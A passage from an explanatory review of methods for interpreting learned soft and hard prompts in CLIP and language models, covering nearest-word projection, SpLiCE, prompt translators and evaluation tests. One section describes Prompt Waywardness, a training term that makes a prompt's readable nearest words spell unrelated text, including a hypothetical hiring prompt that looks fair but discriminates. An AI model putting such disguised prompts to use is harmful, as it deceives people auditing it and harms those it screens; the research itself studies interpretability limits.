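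The second reading rests on "tail", which is a poor match for its vector. Of the 32 words listed for the recurrent network across eight collections, only "independent" is farther from its vector. The two networks' accuracies on the training classes are also within about one percentage point of each other in all four collections in the table, but their word lists share no words. If "wild" and "mountain" explained how the pets prompt works, it would be odd for a prompt translated as "sep", "line", "living" and "marked" to work about as well.

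The lists do agree for a collection of textures, where both include "consecutive" and "line". But the distances also match to four decimal places, which is very unlikely for two different networks, so one row is probably a copy of the other.

### Prompt waywardness

The mismatch between a soft prompt and its nearest words can be much larger than this. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that a soft prompt can do one task well while its nearest words spell out almost any text the researcher chooses. Their experiments used only text. They added a term to the training loss that pulls the vectors towards a chosen target text:

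loss = task error + γ ‖p − e‖² / L,

where p is the soft prompt, e is the sequence of token embeddings for the target text, L is the number of tokens, and γ sets the strength of the pull. With γ at zero, this is ordinary soft-prompt training. With a large γ, the vectors end up at the target's embeddings and the prompt does the task badly. Khashabi and colleagues found that 0.01 was a good compromise for every task.

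They used GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, and five classification tasks. The 62 target texts were unrelated to these tasks; 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large text collection. For each target and task, they trained prompts from three random seeds, along with comparison prompts of the same length without the extra term. They then replaced each vector with its nearest token and measured how many words matched the target.

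| Task | Accuracy without the extra term | Accuracy with it | Relative loss | Word overlap with the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| News stories by topic | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| Questions by type of answer | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

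On four of the five tasks, the nearest words matched at least 94% of the irrelevant text and the prompt lost no more than 2% of its accuracy. An overlap of 94% usually means that one word differs. The exception was the task of sorting questions, and Khashabi and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of learning good prompts for it.

One prompt graded film reviews, and its nearest words were a piece of computer code for keeping a number within limits. The prompt was 50.5% accurate, about the same as the average prompt without the extra term. Another prompt sorted news stories with 89.2% accuracy, and its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts.

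In a few examples, the word that didn't match the target was related to the real task. The target for one review-grading prompt ended in "passive sheep", but the nearest words ended in "terrible sheep", and the accuracy was slightly higher. "Terrible" is one of the five grades. A nearest-word list can therefore contain a clue to the task, but a reader who didn't know the task would have no reason to pick out that word.

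The mismatch was easier to produce in larger models. On positive and negative film reviews, accuracy fell by 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and 0.2% for the largest (1.5 billion). Longer prompts also made it easier. With four vectors, the overlap with the target stayed below 60%, while with 14 or more it was close to 100% and accuracy hardly fell. The short prompts in Pham and colleagues' table may therefore be harder to disguise than CoOp's usual 16 vectors, though the experiments on GPT-2 can't confirm this for CLIP.

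Khashabi and colleagues repeated the experiment with accurate descriptions of each task as the targets. If a soft prompt's nearest words reflected what it does, pulling the vectors towards the right description should reduce accuracy less than pulling them towards an irrelevant text. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.6% with the right descriptions and 1.4% with the irrelevant texts.

Their explanation starts from the fact that projection maps many vectors to the same word. In the three-word vocabulary used earlier to illustrate PEZ, dog was at (1, 0), wolf at (0.8, 0.6) and snow at (0, 1), so the vectors (1, 0), (1, 0.2) and (1.3, −0.5) all have dog as their nearest word. In a real model, the region around every token contains infinitely many such vectors. A deep network can also respond very differently to nearby inputs, because the soft prompt enters at the start and every later layer can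 amplify small differences. The region around a word therefore contains vectors that make the model do unrelated things.

Nearest-word lists therefore fail as explanations, because the list depends only on which region a vector is in, while the model's behaviour depends on where in that region it lies. Not every list is necessarily wrong, since Khashabi and colleagues added a loss term to make their prompts misleading, and ordinary training has no such term. But good performance is no evidence that the nearest words are right, because the misleading prompts performed well too. A developer could also use such a prompt to deceive people. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. The prompt's nearest words describe a fair procedure, but its vectors discriminate against a minority group.

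The result doesn't directly refute hard prompts. PEZ also projects vectors to their nearest tokens, but it computes the loss on those tokens, so the score measures how well the words a reader sees perform. Khashabi and colleagues' warning applies to searches that score a vector for performance and its nearest words for readability. Such a search can find a vector that performs well and whose nearest words form a readable sentence unrelated to the task.

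### Replacing the vectors with their nearest words

A simple way to check a nearest-word list is to put the words into the prompt in place of the vectors. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports this test on Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that answers in words. The researchers inserted one to three learned vectors between the image and the question, and trained them on ten labelled images to improve the model's object detection. They measured success with a standard detection score from 0 to 100.

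Across nine image collections, the model averaged 8.9 with the plain question, 13.1 with the learned vectors, and 9.9 when the vectors were replaced by their nearest words. The words therefore kept about a quarter of the improvement. The study's main text says they kept most of it, but its appendix gives 33%, and only for the six collections where the words helped. In two others, the model scored lower with the words than with the plain question.

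Even the part the researchers kept may reveal little about meaning. They started training from the embedding of a blank space and report that the nearest text token was usually still the space afterwards. A list of the nearest words for such a prompt would be mostly blank, and adding a blank to the question may be enough to change the score a little.

In the same study, the nearest words to some learned prompts carried no information, although nobody had trained the prompts to have this property. The researchers taught a smaller Qwen model, used without images, to add or multiply numbers by training ten vectors for each of four versions of the task. The prompts worked, with between 86% and 100% of answers exactly right. But the nearest token to each of the 40 vectors was the same rare musical symbol, for both addition and multiplication.

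The researchers also compared the trained vectors from the detection task with embeddings of image patches, the small squares into which the model divides a picture. When the question left out the class name, the patches nearest to the vectors showed the object the model had to find, but when the name was included, they didn't. The researchers interpret this to mean that the vectors supply whatever the question lacks, and so act as general instructions when the class name is present.

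The nearest patches fail the swap test more badly than the nearest text. When the patches replaced the vectors, the average score fell to 5.3, below the score with no vectors, and the model produced no usable detections in three collections.

### SpLiCE and PromptSpLiCE

Nearest-word lists describe each vector separately, before the text encoder has processed it. Another approach translates the encoder's output, the single embedding that CLIP compares with an image. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) introduced a method for writing a CLIP embedding as a weighted sum of the embeddings of ordinary words, using as few words as possible. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes how this method works for images. The dictionary of words is fixed beforehand and the method leaves CLIP unchanged, so the weights are an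 interpretation made afterwards.

Kamiya and colleagues apply this method to learned prompts, under the name PromptSpLiCE. Their dictionary consists of the 10,000 most frequent words in a large set of web captions. They subtract the average word embedding from every embedding, because CLIP's text embeddings have a large component in common that would otherwise hide the differences, and rescale each to length 1. They then find the weights

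w* = argmin over w ≥ 0 of ½ ‖Cw − z‖² + λ Σ_j w_j,

where z is the embedding of a complete prompt, including the class name, and each column of C is the embedding of one dictionary word. The first term measures how far the mixture is from z. The second charges for every unit of weight, which pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. A larger λ gives a shorter list of words and a worse match.

In the three-word vocabulary, ignoring the subtraction of the average, the vector (0.8, 0.6) can be written exactly as wolf or as 0.8 dog plus 0.6 snow. The method picks wolf because its total weight is lower, at 1 rather than 1.4.

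Kamiya and colleagues ran CoOp on 11 image collections, starting from "a photo of a" and training with 16 images per class. For each class, they computed the mixture before and after training and compared the ten highest-weighted words. On average, only 1.6 of the original ten were still in the top ten after training. Another 6.8 had dropped below 100th place, and 6.8 of the new top ten had been below 100th place before training.

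| Class | Words that stayed near the top | Words that fell | Words that rose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual crop land, in satellite photographs | none labelled | farmland, crops | defend, baseman |
| 2012 Fiat 500 convertible | fiat, convertible | none labelled | poles, typewriter |
| Moon orchid | orchids | moon, orchid, bulb | checkers, joined, peel |
| Wristwatch | watches, smartwatch | wrist | patent, bathtub |

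The words changed most for the satellite photographs, where an average of 0.3 of the original ten remained. CoOp also improved accuracy most on this collection, by 60.3 percentage points. Across the 11 collections, larger changes in the words tended to go with larger gains in accuracy (correlation 0.64). Kamiya and colleagues call this result exploratory because it rests on 11 points and the satellite collection is extreme.

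The list is more likely a poor description of the embedding's geometry than evidence that CoOp taught CLIP to find farmland by looking for something like baseball players. "Baseman" also rose for a class of lined textures, which is equally unrelated to baseball. CoOp's prompts may tend to drift towards that word whatever the class.

Kamiya and colleagues offer some mathematical intuition for why the obvious words don't simply grow stronger. They calculate how much the loss would change if the weight of one dictionary word changed slightly. The answer depends on

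fᵀ(I − zzᵀ)c,

where f is the image embedding, z is here the prompt's rebuilt embedding, c is the word's vector and I − zzᵀ removes the part of c that already points along the prompt. If the prompt for crop land already points towards "farmland", adding more of that word hardly turns it, and the similarity to the image barely changes. A word in a new direction that also agrees with the image changes it more. This describes what would help if training adjusted the weights directly. CoOp adjusts the vectors at the input, so the formula doesn't explain why any particular word rose.

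The researchers list several reasons for caution, the most serious being that the weights are not unique. The dictionary contains many words with similar embeddings, and one can replace another with little effect on the match. If the three-word vocabulary also contained "husky", almost in the same direction as "wolf", a tiny change in the vector could move nearly all the weight from one word to the other with hardly any change in meaning. In the moon orchid example, "orchids" stayed near the top while "orchid" fell. Some of the turnover in the top ten may therefore come from the method itself. Comparing the lists from two CoOp runs with different random seeds would show how much.

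A close match to the prompt's embedding also takes far more than ten words. With λ at 0.01, the mixture for a learned prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original but used about 450 words. Kamiya and colleagues say this isn't a concise explanation, and they did not measure how well the top ten words alone match the embedding.

Even at 0.98, using the rebuilt embedding could shift a prompt's similarity to an image by nearly 0.2 in the worst case, and a gap of 0.04 was enough to decide between dog and cat in the earlier example. Most errors will be much smaller, but we would need to test CLIP's predictions with the rebuilt embedding to know whether it still classifies images the same way.

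The study also doesn't test whether removing the "baseman" component from the learned embedding makes CLIP worse at recognising crop land. If the removal had no effect, the word would be irrelevant whatever its weight. Kamiya and colleagues note that a related method, PatchSAE, includes this kind of intervention test for features in CLIP's image encoder.

Phrases might be easier to interpret than single words. *Concept Based Continuous Prompts for Interpretable Text Classification* (Chen, Li and He, 2024) objects that lists of single words have no overall meaning. In text-only models, it replaces the soft prompt with a weighted combination of phrases that GPT-4o wrote to describe each class, such as "Profiles of athletes and their journeys to success" for sports news. With BERT-Large and a single learned vector, the combinations were nearly as accurate as the original soft prompts on film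 reviews (75.2% against 77.3%, averaged over different amounts of training data).

The phrases read much better than "baseman", but they are weak evidence of what the prompt learned. GPT-4o wrote them from the class names, so they would sound right whatever the soft prompt had learned. The method also starts from the phrases' embeddings and adjusts them during training, so the final vectors may no longer match the phrases' meaning. Chen and colleagues prove that some combination of phrase vectors can always match a soft prompt as closely as desired, but the proof lets those vectors take any values, so it doesn't guarantee that the actual phrases describe the prompt.

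### Having a model describe the vectors

A language model can process a soft prompt, so it may also be able to put one into words. Ramati and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a method called InSPEcT. As Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill explain in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026), InSPEcT copies the activations from one layer of the model as it processes the soft prompt. It then inserts them into another layer while the same model processes a second prompt designed to elicit a description of the task.

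The result depends heavily on which two layers the researcher chooses, and most pairs produce nonsense. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text-only model, has 1,024 possible pairs. Kongsomjit and colleagues chose a pair by comparing the resulting descriptions with the correct ones, so the method needs some tasks whose descriptions are already known. For a soft prompt trained to sort questions by type of answer, InSPEcT produced text about a final answer of 6.

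Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a translator instead. They trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors for each of 539 text tasks that had written instructions. They then trained a copy of Llama to take the vectors as input and write the instructions, adding ten paraphrases of each instruction as extra training examples. To test the translator, they ran it on soft prompts for 96 new tasks, gave its output to the original model as an ordinary prompt, and scored the model's answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct answers.

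The soft prompts averaged about 0.70 and the translations 0.22, so the translations kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance. InSPEcT kept 13%. In 84% of cases, the translation did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task, compared with 47% for InSPEcT. These translations were the best of ten attempts for each task, chosen on the training examples, and a single attempt per task scored 0.18.

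The translator only partly explains the low score. The original human-written instructions scored only about 0.24 on a similar test with the training tasks, far below the soft prompts. A soft prompt evidently contains a lot that a task description leaves out, perhaps including the exact form of the expected answers. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator learned to describe the task but not how the soft prompt solves it, because its training data contained only task descriptions.

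That gap matters most for detecting biases. If a soft prompt for sorting reviews had learned to rely on the names of certain directors, this translator would probably still describe it as sorting reviews. Kongsomjit and colleagues also built a second translator that lists the categories a soft prompt was trained to distinguish. For one prompt it correctly named all five (pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow), although the model classified only 41% of sentences correctly with that prompt. The researchers suggest that the prompt may contain the right instructions and the model may be failing to carry them out. Either way, the translation described the intended task but did not show how the model was getting most of the answers wrong.

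Fluent translations can also be completely wrong. For a prompt that graded film reviews on a five-point scale, the main translator wrote clear instructions for recognising invitations and requests to share tweets. It identified the categories in the other six outside tasks the researchers tested, but nothing in the wording of the film-review translation would warn a reader that it was wrong.

The study of Qwen3-VL tested whether the model could describe its own vectors without a trained translator. In the arithmetic experiment, when the question contained only the vectors, the model returned fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts. The descriptions improved sharply when the vectors came before numbers, as they had in training. For the addition prompt followed by 53 and 93, the model described the task as finding the sum of the two numbers.

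The model may not need to read the vectors as language to do this. The vectors make it add, and it may be describing the operation it is about to perform. Such a description would still be useful, but it would describe only the prompt's effect in that context. The descriptions were also unreliable, and their accuracy didn't track how well the prompts worked. The prompt for adding single-digit numbers gave the right answer 96% of the time, yet the model often described the task as continuing a sequence.

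*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* applies a method called SOFT2HARD to images. This method also keeps the learned vectors in context while the model describes the objects to be detected in each training image. A text-only step then condenses the descriptions into one instruction. The researchers give that instruction to the original model, without the vectors, and measure how well it detects objects in new images. As a control, they repeat the whole procedure without the vectors at any stage.

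| Input to the model, besides the image | Average detection score, 20 collections |
| --- | --- |
| Class names only | 10.8 |
| Instruction written without the learned vectors | 12.2 |
| Instruction written with the learned vectors | 12.5 |
| Class names and the learned vectors themselves | 14.7 |

The translated prompt scored 12.5, the same as DetPO, a dedicated method for finding detection prompts. But the control shows that nearly all of the improvement over the class names comes from having the model describe the pictures and summarise the descriptions. The soft prompt adds 0.3 points. It raised the score in ten collections, by 1.9 points on average, and lowered it in the other ten, by 1.4 on average. Retraining the soft prompt with a different random seed typically changed its score by 20–28%, so an average difference of 0.3 points is hard to tell from noise.

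The vectors may have made a real difference for aerial photographs, where the score rose from 5.5 to 9.6, and for documents, where it rose from 8.2 to 10.8. The researchers report that descriptions written with the vectors in place mentioned finer details of the objects. But aerial photographs and documents each account for only two of the 20 collections.

In a last comparison, to measure how much the translation lost, the researchers loaded the learned vectors, unchanged, into Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model whose embeddings have the same length. Soft prompts are usually specific to one model, but these vectors still raised the newer model's score in 13 of the 20 collections. They outscored their written translations in 18 of the 20. The translations averaged 9.3, slightly below the 9.9 that the newer model reached with class names alone.

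## How are these explanations tested?

Researchers test translated soft prompts by putting the words back into the model and measuring how well it performs. Hard prompts have a wider range of tests, but most come from work on reproducing pictures. Mallick and colleagues note that standard evaluations of prompt inversion measure how closely the new pictures and texts resemble the originals, and how readable people find the prompts. None of these measurements directly records which words a model responded to. A good result supports an explanation only if other causes of that result are unlikely.

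### The score that the search maximised

The simplest check is the CLIP similarity between the picture and the text the search found, but a high value shows only that the model places the two close together. Williams and colleagues used pictures with known prompts, and every token search they tried found text with a higher CLIP similarity than the true prompt.

The searches had an advantage, because they looked for whatever text CLIP places nearest to the finished picture, while the people who typed those prompts were writing for an image generator. But the text that produced a picture is usually a reasonable description of it, and here it scored lower than strings that were mostly gibberish, so a higher score doesn't mean a better description.

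A prompt can also score well for reasons that have little to do with the picture. In *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) discuss hub embeddings, which lie close to many unrelated examples, and warn that they may undermine automatic evaluation metrics. Researchers can check for this by scoring the prompt against unrelated pictures. If the prompt for the dog on the lawn has a similarity of 0.40 to its own photograph but averages 0.38 on harbours, kitchens and portraits (invented figures), they can learn almost nothing about the dog from the prompt's high score.

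### Optimised prompts against plain captions

Williams and colleagues compared seven methods on 100 human-written prompts, with ten pictures from each. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate two new pictures from every prompt that a method recovered. For each method and original prompt, they compared the 20 new pictures with the ten originals.

Five of the methods search through tokens: PEZ, GCG, random search and two versions of AutoDAN. AutoDAN builds a prompt one token at a time, and one version uses the language model GPT-2 to favour readable text. The other two methods use models that can describe pictures. BLIP-2 writes a caption. PRISM has GPT-4o mini write several prompts, generates pictures from them, and revises the prompts after comparing those pictures with the target.

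The researchers compared the pictures using the Fréchet inception distance (FID) and the kernel inception distance (KID). Both measure how far apart two sets of pictures are in the features that an image-recognition network extracts, so lower is better. They also embedded the recovered and true prompts with a separate language model and measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings.

| Prompt | FID | KID | Similarity to the true prompt |
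| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True prompt | 209.8 | −0.001 | not applicable |
| PRISM | 262.0 | 0.0385 | 0.440 |
| BLIP-2 caption | 270.1 | 0.0489 | 0.397 |
| PEZ | 280.4 | 0.0482 | 0.346 |

The true prompts don't reach an FID of zero because the generator produces different pictures each time and small sets of pictures inflate FID. KID corrects for set size, and the true prompts score about zero on it. AutoDAN with the language model reached a text similarity of 0.355, and its pictures were closer in quality to those from the captions. Without the language model, AutoDAN did about as badly as GCG and random search.

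Ranking by CLIP similarity almost reversed the order, with all five token searches scoring above PRISM, the BLIP-2 captions and the true prompts. Williams and colleagues conclude that CLIP similarity is a poor measure of the relationship between prompts and the pictures they produce.

The captions' advantage over PEZ is small. BLIP-2 is ahead by 10 points on FID, but PEZ is very slightly ahead on KID. Still, BLIP-2 matched a 3,000-step search with a caption of about 11 tokens, and it clearly beat GCG and random search. PRISM's larger lead comes partly from extra information, because it can compare its own attempts with the target.

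The prompts for the goblin picture show differences that these scores leave out. The original prompt asked for a friendly goblin with a big nose and wide eyes, covered in branches and moss, and named three artists. BLIP-2 described a "green troll in a tree", and PRISM returned "Friendly green goblin face, smiling" followed by details of the background. Random search found the word "goblin". GCG didn't, but its prompt contained "greener", "ears", "trees" and "criticalrole", along with "cohen" and "substantially", which have no obvious link to the picture.

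Williams and colleagues interpret "criticalrole" as a short way to evoke the creatures of Dungeons & Dragons. They suggest that GCG can use this token because it doesn't have to fit it into a sentence. This is a reasonable guess from reading the prompt, but they would have to remove or replace the token to test it.

People reading the prompts can also miss things. The readable version of AutoDAN produced "character from Magic Treefolk", and the researchers knew of no film, book or game with that name. But treefolk are a type of creature in the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, and PEZ's prompt for the same goblin contains "mtg", the game's usual abbreviation. Both searches may have found a real association that the researchers didn't recognise.

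### Regenerated pictures and their judges

A search can exploit errors in the model it uses, so researchers usually score the results with a different model. Wen and colleagues scored PEZ's pictures with a separate CLIP model, which they call a neutral metric.

Kim and colleagues searched with one CLIP model and judged the results with another, but the second model was only a partly independent check because both had been trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images. If something in that collection led one model to treat two different scenes as alike, it probably had the same effect on the other.

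Mallick and colleagues therefore added two measures from outside the CLIP family. DINO, an image network trained without captions, scores how similar two pictures are. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look to a person, so lower scores are better. The table shows results for everyday photographs regenerated with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

| Method | CLIP (higher is better) | DINO (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
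| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Description by a vision-language model | 0.763 | 0.597 | 0.679 |
| STEPS | 0.736 | 0.419 | 0.706 |
| BLIP caption | 0.727 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| VGD | 0.713 | 0.402 | 0.696 |

STEPS, which searches for tokens, does better than the plain caption on CLIP similarity but worse on the other two measures. The description from a vision-language model does best on all three.

The problem is worse when a method is trained on the measure later used to evaluate it. *PROMPTMINER* (2025) introduced a method that learns to recover prompts by trial and error, with image similarity as the reward. Mallick and colleagues compared it with their own method, PROVE, on AI-generated art drawn by Flux.1-dev. PromptMiner led on CLIP similarity, the kind of score it had trained to maximise, at 0.890 against 0.853, but the two were nearly level on DINO, at 0.742 and 0.741, and both scored 0.560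 on LPIPS.

A close match between the original image and one generated from the prompt is still only indirect evidence about the prompt's words, because generators add details that the prompt doesn't mention. The prompt "a brown dog lying down" may be credited with describing a lawn if the generator happens to draw one.

The words may also come from a model other than the one under study. PROVE uses a vision-language model to propose descriptions and CLIP to filter them. The researchers altered the target pictures imperceptibly so that CLIP's image encoder would encode them incorrectly. On everyday photographs drawn by Flux, PROVE's DINO score barely changed, from 0.660 to 0.654, which they attribute to the attack affecting only the filter. The small change also suggests that PROVE's prompts reveal little about CLIP.

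### Comparing the text with a known prompt

When an image is AI-generated, researchers may know its prompt and can compare the recovered text with it. This is the most direct test of whether a method found the right description. Even the best methods do only moderately well. On art generated by Flux, Mallick and colleagues measured a text similarity of 0.470 for PROVE, 0.466 for a vision-language model's description, 0.405 for VGD, 0.372 for STEPS and 0.154 for PH2P.

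Part of the gap is unavoidable because many different prompts can produce nearly the same picture, and some words leave no visible trace. The goblin prompt included three artists' names, and no method could be expected to recover all three from the picture alone.

*VI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering prompts from AI-generated videos, averages two scores. GPT-4o compares the recovered prompt with the true one, and a separate evaluation compares the regenerated video with the original. For explanation, it is better to keep the scores separate, because a prompt with the wrong words that reproduces the video well could have the same average as one with the right words that reproduces it badly.

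A real photograph has no true prompt, so researchers use a person's caption instead. VGD's language model came close to the full method's score on this kind of text comparison without using the picture. Even a true prompt records only what someone asked the generator to draw. It might miss what CLIP responds to in the picture, which could be a watermark or a patch of grass that nobody asked for.

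### Moving a prompt to another model

Wen and colleagues tested whether prompts still work on models that were not used to find them. They ran PEZ on GPT-2 Large, a text-only language model, to find prompts for judging film reviews. They then tested the five most accurate prompts, unchanged, on four larger models. The baseline was the same template, "It was" followed by a gap for the model's answer, without the optimised tokens.

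| Model | Template only | With PEZ's tokens | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large (used in the search) | 80.84% | 88.05% | 7.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 73.85% | 79.72% | 5.9 |
| T5-LM-XL | 52.75% | 63.30% | 10.6 |
| OPT, 2.7 billion parameters | 72.48% | 77.18% | 4.7 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion parameters | 58.72% | 72.39% | 13.7 |

The tokens helped every model, though the gain of 4.7 points has a standard error of 3.8. A soft prompt reached 93.35% on GPT-2 Large, but the researchers couldn't use it on the other models.

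Prompts for sorting news stories by topic transferred less reliably. Without the fluency penalty, they raised accuracy from 58.3% to 77.1% on GPT-2 Large, but only from 52.4% to 59.5% on GPT-2 XL, with a standard deviation of 8.6. With the penalty, they reached 67.6% on GPT-2 XL.

Prompts optimised on one CLIP model can fail completely on another. Jin and colleagues optimised prompts on a small CLIP model, using 16 labelled images per class, and tested them on two groups of larger models from several developers.

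| Prompts | Five medium-sized models | Four larger models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain template | 76.8% | 78.8% |
| PEZ | 58.9% | 57.6% |
| English descriptions chosen by their own method | 82.1% | 84.2% |

The test that produced the "hey darby pls violets" prompt for pugs had a similar result. PEZ's tokens helped the model used for the search but hurt a larger model from the same developer. Jin and colleagues conclude that a prompt doesn't transfer between models just because it is text, and that prompts transfer better when they stay close to readable language.

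Fitting one model more closely can also reduce transfer slightly. When the researchers tuned their method to fit the original model better, accuracy on that model rose from 73.4% to 74.4%, but accuracy on the medium-sized models fell from 82.2% to 81.5%.

Researchers have also tried prompts from one image generator in others. Kim and colleagues reused prompts from Stable Diffusion in Midjourney and DALL-E 2, and Li and colleagues tried theirs in DALL-E 3 and Ideogram 2.0. Both groups present example pictures rather than scores.

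A prompt that transfers successfully to other models has probably captured something real, but what it captured may be common to many models. PEZ's printed prompt for film reviews contains "negative vibe", "immature" and "energetic screenplay". Models that learned from similar web text will associate these words with film reviews and their verdicts, so the prompt can help all of them without showing how any one of them reaches its answer.

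A prompt that accurately explains one model may also fail to transfer to another. For the imaginary CLIP model that learned to recognise dogs by the grass around them, "Mown turf, summer" would be a good description of what the model responds to, but it would do badly on a model that had learned from dogs photographed indoors. A researcher who kept only prompts that transfer would discard this one, and with it the evidence of the first model's bias.

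When a prompt fails to transfer to another model, the reason is unclear too. The prompt for pugs might reflect a real peculiarity of one CLIP model, or it might just fit the 16 training images. Testing it on new images with the original model would help distinguish the two.

Even readable prompts that transfer may not describe anything visible in an image. Jin and colleagues' method picked sentences to tell beagles from basset hounds. The first-round sentences describe ears and legs, while later rounds add that beagles enjoy socialising with people and that both breeds tend to follow scents. These sentences corrected some mistakes on the training pictures, even though a photograph doesn't show whether a dog enjoys company.

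### Changing or deleting a word

If a word in a prompt does what a reader thinks it does, changing it should have a predictable effect. Kim and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they changed "winter" to "spring" in a recovered prompt. They also changed the number of objects, the background and the species of animal, and VGD's prompts produced the intended change in their examples. When they asked for four wolves, PEZ and Textual Inversion, a method that learns a soft prompt for an image, failed to change the number.

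These are selected examples without success rates. They show that VGD's prompts contain ordinary words for the season, the animals and their number, and that Stable Diffusion follows those words. But Stable Diffusion would probably also follow "spring" in a caption a person wrote. To show that the search made a difference, the researchers would need to make the same edits to a plain caption and compare the results. The test also examines the generator, so it doesn't show whether "winter" contributed anything to CLIP's match with the original picture.

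Deleting a word tests that more directly. The researcher removes a token, scores the remaining prompt again and records the difference:

effect of token i = s(whole prompt) − s(prompt without token i),

where s is the CLIP similarity. This is easy to compute but can mislead when words overlap in meaning. Suppose "dog puppy lawn" scores 0.30. Without "dog" it scores 0.29, without "puppy" it also scores 0.29, and without both it scores 0.20 (invented figures). Single deletions would suggest that neither word matters much, although together they account for a third of the score. The opposite happens with "ice cream", where deleting either word may cost nearly the whole effect.

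Deleting a word also shortens the prompt and moves the later tokens to new positions, which can change the score on its own. Replacing the word with a random one that has the same number of tokens avoids this.

### When the class name does the work

A large replacement test produced one of the clearest warnings about readable prompts. Several methods add descriptions to a class name, as in "California gull, which has yellow legs", and accuracy often rises. In *Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Learn Discoverable Visual Concepts*, Zang, Yun and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is because CLIP recognises the described features, such as the legs. They shuffled the descriptions, giving each class name descriptions written for other classes. In another version, they kept the correct descriptions and removed the class names.

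| Text for each class | Birds (200 species) | Food (101 dishes) | Everyday objects (10 classes) | Average of nine collections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class name only | 63.1% | 91.8% | 96.2% | 75.9% |
| Name and correct descriptions | 63.5% | 92.4% | 96.6% | 76.8% |
| Name and shuffled descriptions | 62.1% | 91.6% | 95.0% | 75.3% |
| Correct descriptions only | 5.3% | 3.6% | 70.7% | 16.8% |

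Using correct descriptions instead of shuffled ones raised the score by about 1.5 points, while removing the names lowered it by 60 points. The prompts worked mostly because they contained the name. Zang and colleagues call this a shortcut because the model gets the right answer for a reason other than the one the prompt suggests.

The descriptions still carried some information. Across 200 kinds of bird, accuracy with the descriptions alone was 5.3%, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Accuracy was much higher on ten everyday classes, such as ships and frogs, which have little in common.

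*Waffling around for Performance* (2023) replaced descriptions written by a language model with random words or strings of characters. With one CLIP model, average accuracy was 58.57% with the random text and 58.56% with the descriptions. With two other CLIP models, accuracy was 0.2 and 0.6 points lower with the random text. The researchers suggest that much of the descriptions' benefit comes from averaging over several prompts per class, whatever the prompts contain.

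Optimised prompts for classification usually include the class name, so their accuracy may come from the name rather than the optimised words. If accuracy hardly changes when random words replace the optimised words, the optimised words explain little.

Zang and colleagues still looked for visual concepts in CLIP. They collected general descriptions such as "white belly" from a large set of captioned images and kept those that CLIP could recognise reliably in suitable pictures. They then built a classifier that scores each image against every description and combines the scores with learned weights. The descriptions contain no class names, so the classifier can't use them as a shortcut.

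On the bird photographs, this classifier was right 83.4% of the time. It was still right 68.5% of the time when the researchers instead picked descriptions at random from those a language model had proposed, so the random selection would look fairly good if judged by accuracy alone.

A stricter test replaced CLIP's scores with a list of which attributes each species really has, according to a language model. If the classifier used the descriptions in their ordinary sense, it should still identify the birds from a correct list. Accuracy was 44.6% with the selected descriptions and 3.6% with the randomly chosen ones. Some drop was likely anyway, because the attribute lists may contain errors and yes-or-no values differ from the scores the classifier learned from. But a drop from 68.5% to 3.6% suggests that the randomly chosen descriptions worked mainly as numerical features, with little connection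 to their meaning.

### Asking people

Zang and colleagues also hired people to check the descriptions. They took 100 images from each collection and asked three people whether the most heavily weighted descriptions applied to each image, then used the majority answer. For the birds, people accepted 67.3% of the selected descriptions and 24.2% of the randomly chosen ones. They checked only images that the classifier had identified correctly, so the classifier using randomly chosen descriptions was often right even though most of its top descriptions were false.

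Pairs of annotators agreed 69.4% of the time on a yes-or-no question, where random answers would agree about half the time, so the judgements were fairly noisy. The annotators were also asked only whether the description was true of the picture. A person can confirm that a gull has yellow legs without knowing whether CLIP's score for "yellow legs" depends on the legs.

In most other human studies, people judge pictures, not words. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues chose the picture most similar to the original and the one that best applied the original's style to something new. For the style question, 52.6% picked VGD's. In the study for *PROMPTMINER*, participants compared 30 target images with the results of seven methods and rated each from 0 to 5. They saw neither the method names nor the prompts, which is sensible for preventing bias when judging likeness but means the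 ratings give no information about the words.

Some researchers now use an AI model as the judge instead of people. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 score how well the recovered prompt and the regenerated picture each matched the target. Their method received 8.7 for the prompt and 8.2 for the picture, compared with 8.1 and 7.5 for VGD. An AI judge is cheap and can evaluate the text directly. Like the human annotators, though, it can assess whether a description fits a picture but has no access to what another model responded to.

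### A protocol for one claim

These tests are more useful in combination, with controls that could show the explanation to be wrong. Suppose a search on dog photographs keeps returning words such as "lawn" and "turf", and a researcher suspects that a CLIP model relies partly on grass when it classifies a picture as a dog. The following steps would test the claim:

1. Write the claim down, along with a list of words that will count as "grass words" and a result that would refute the claim. Here, the claim fails if dogs and cats are no more likely to be classified as dogs on grass than indoors.
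2. Divide 200 dog photographs into 100 for the search and 100 held-out images that the search never uses.
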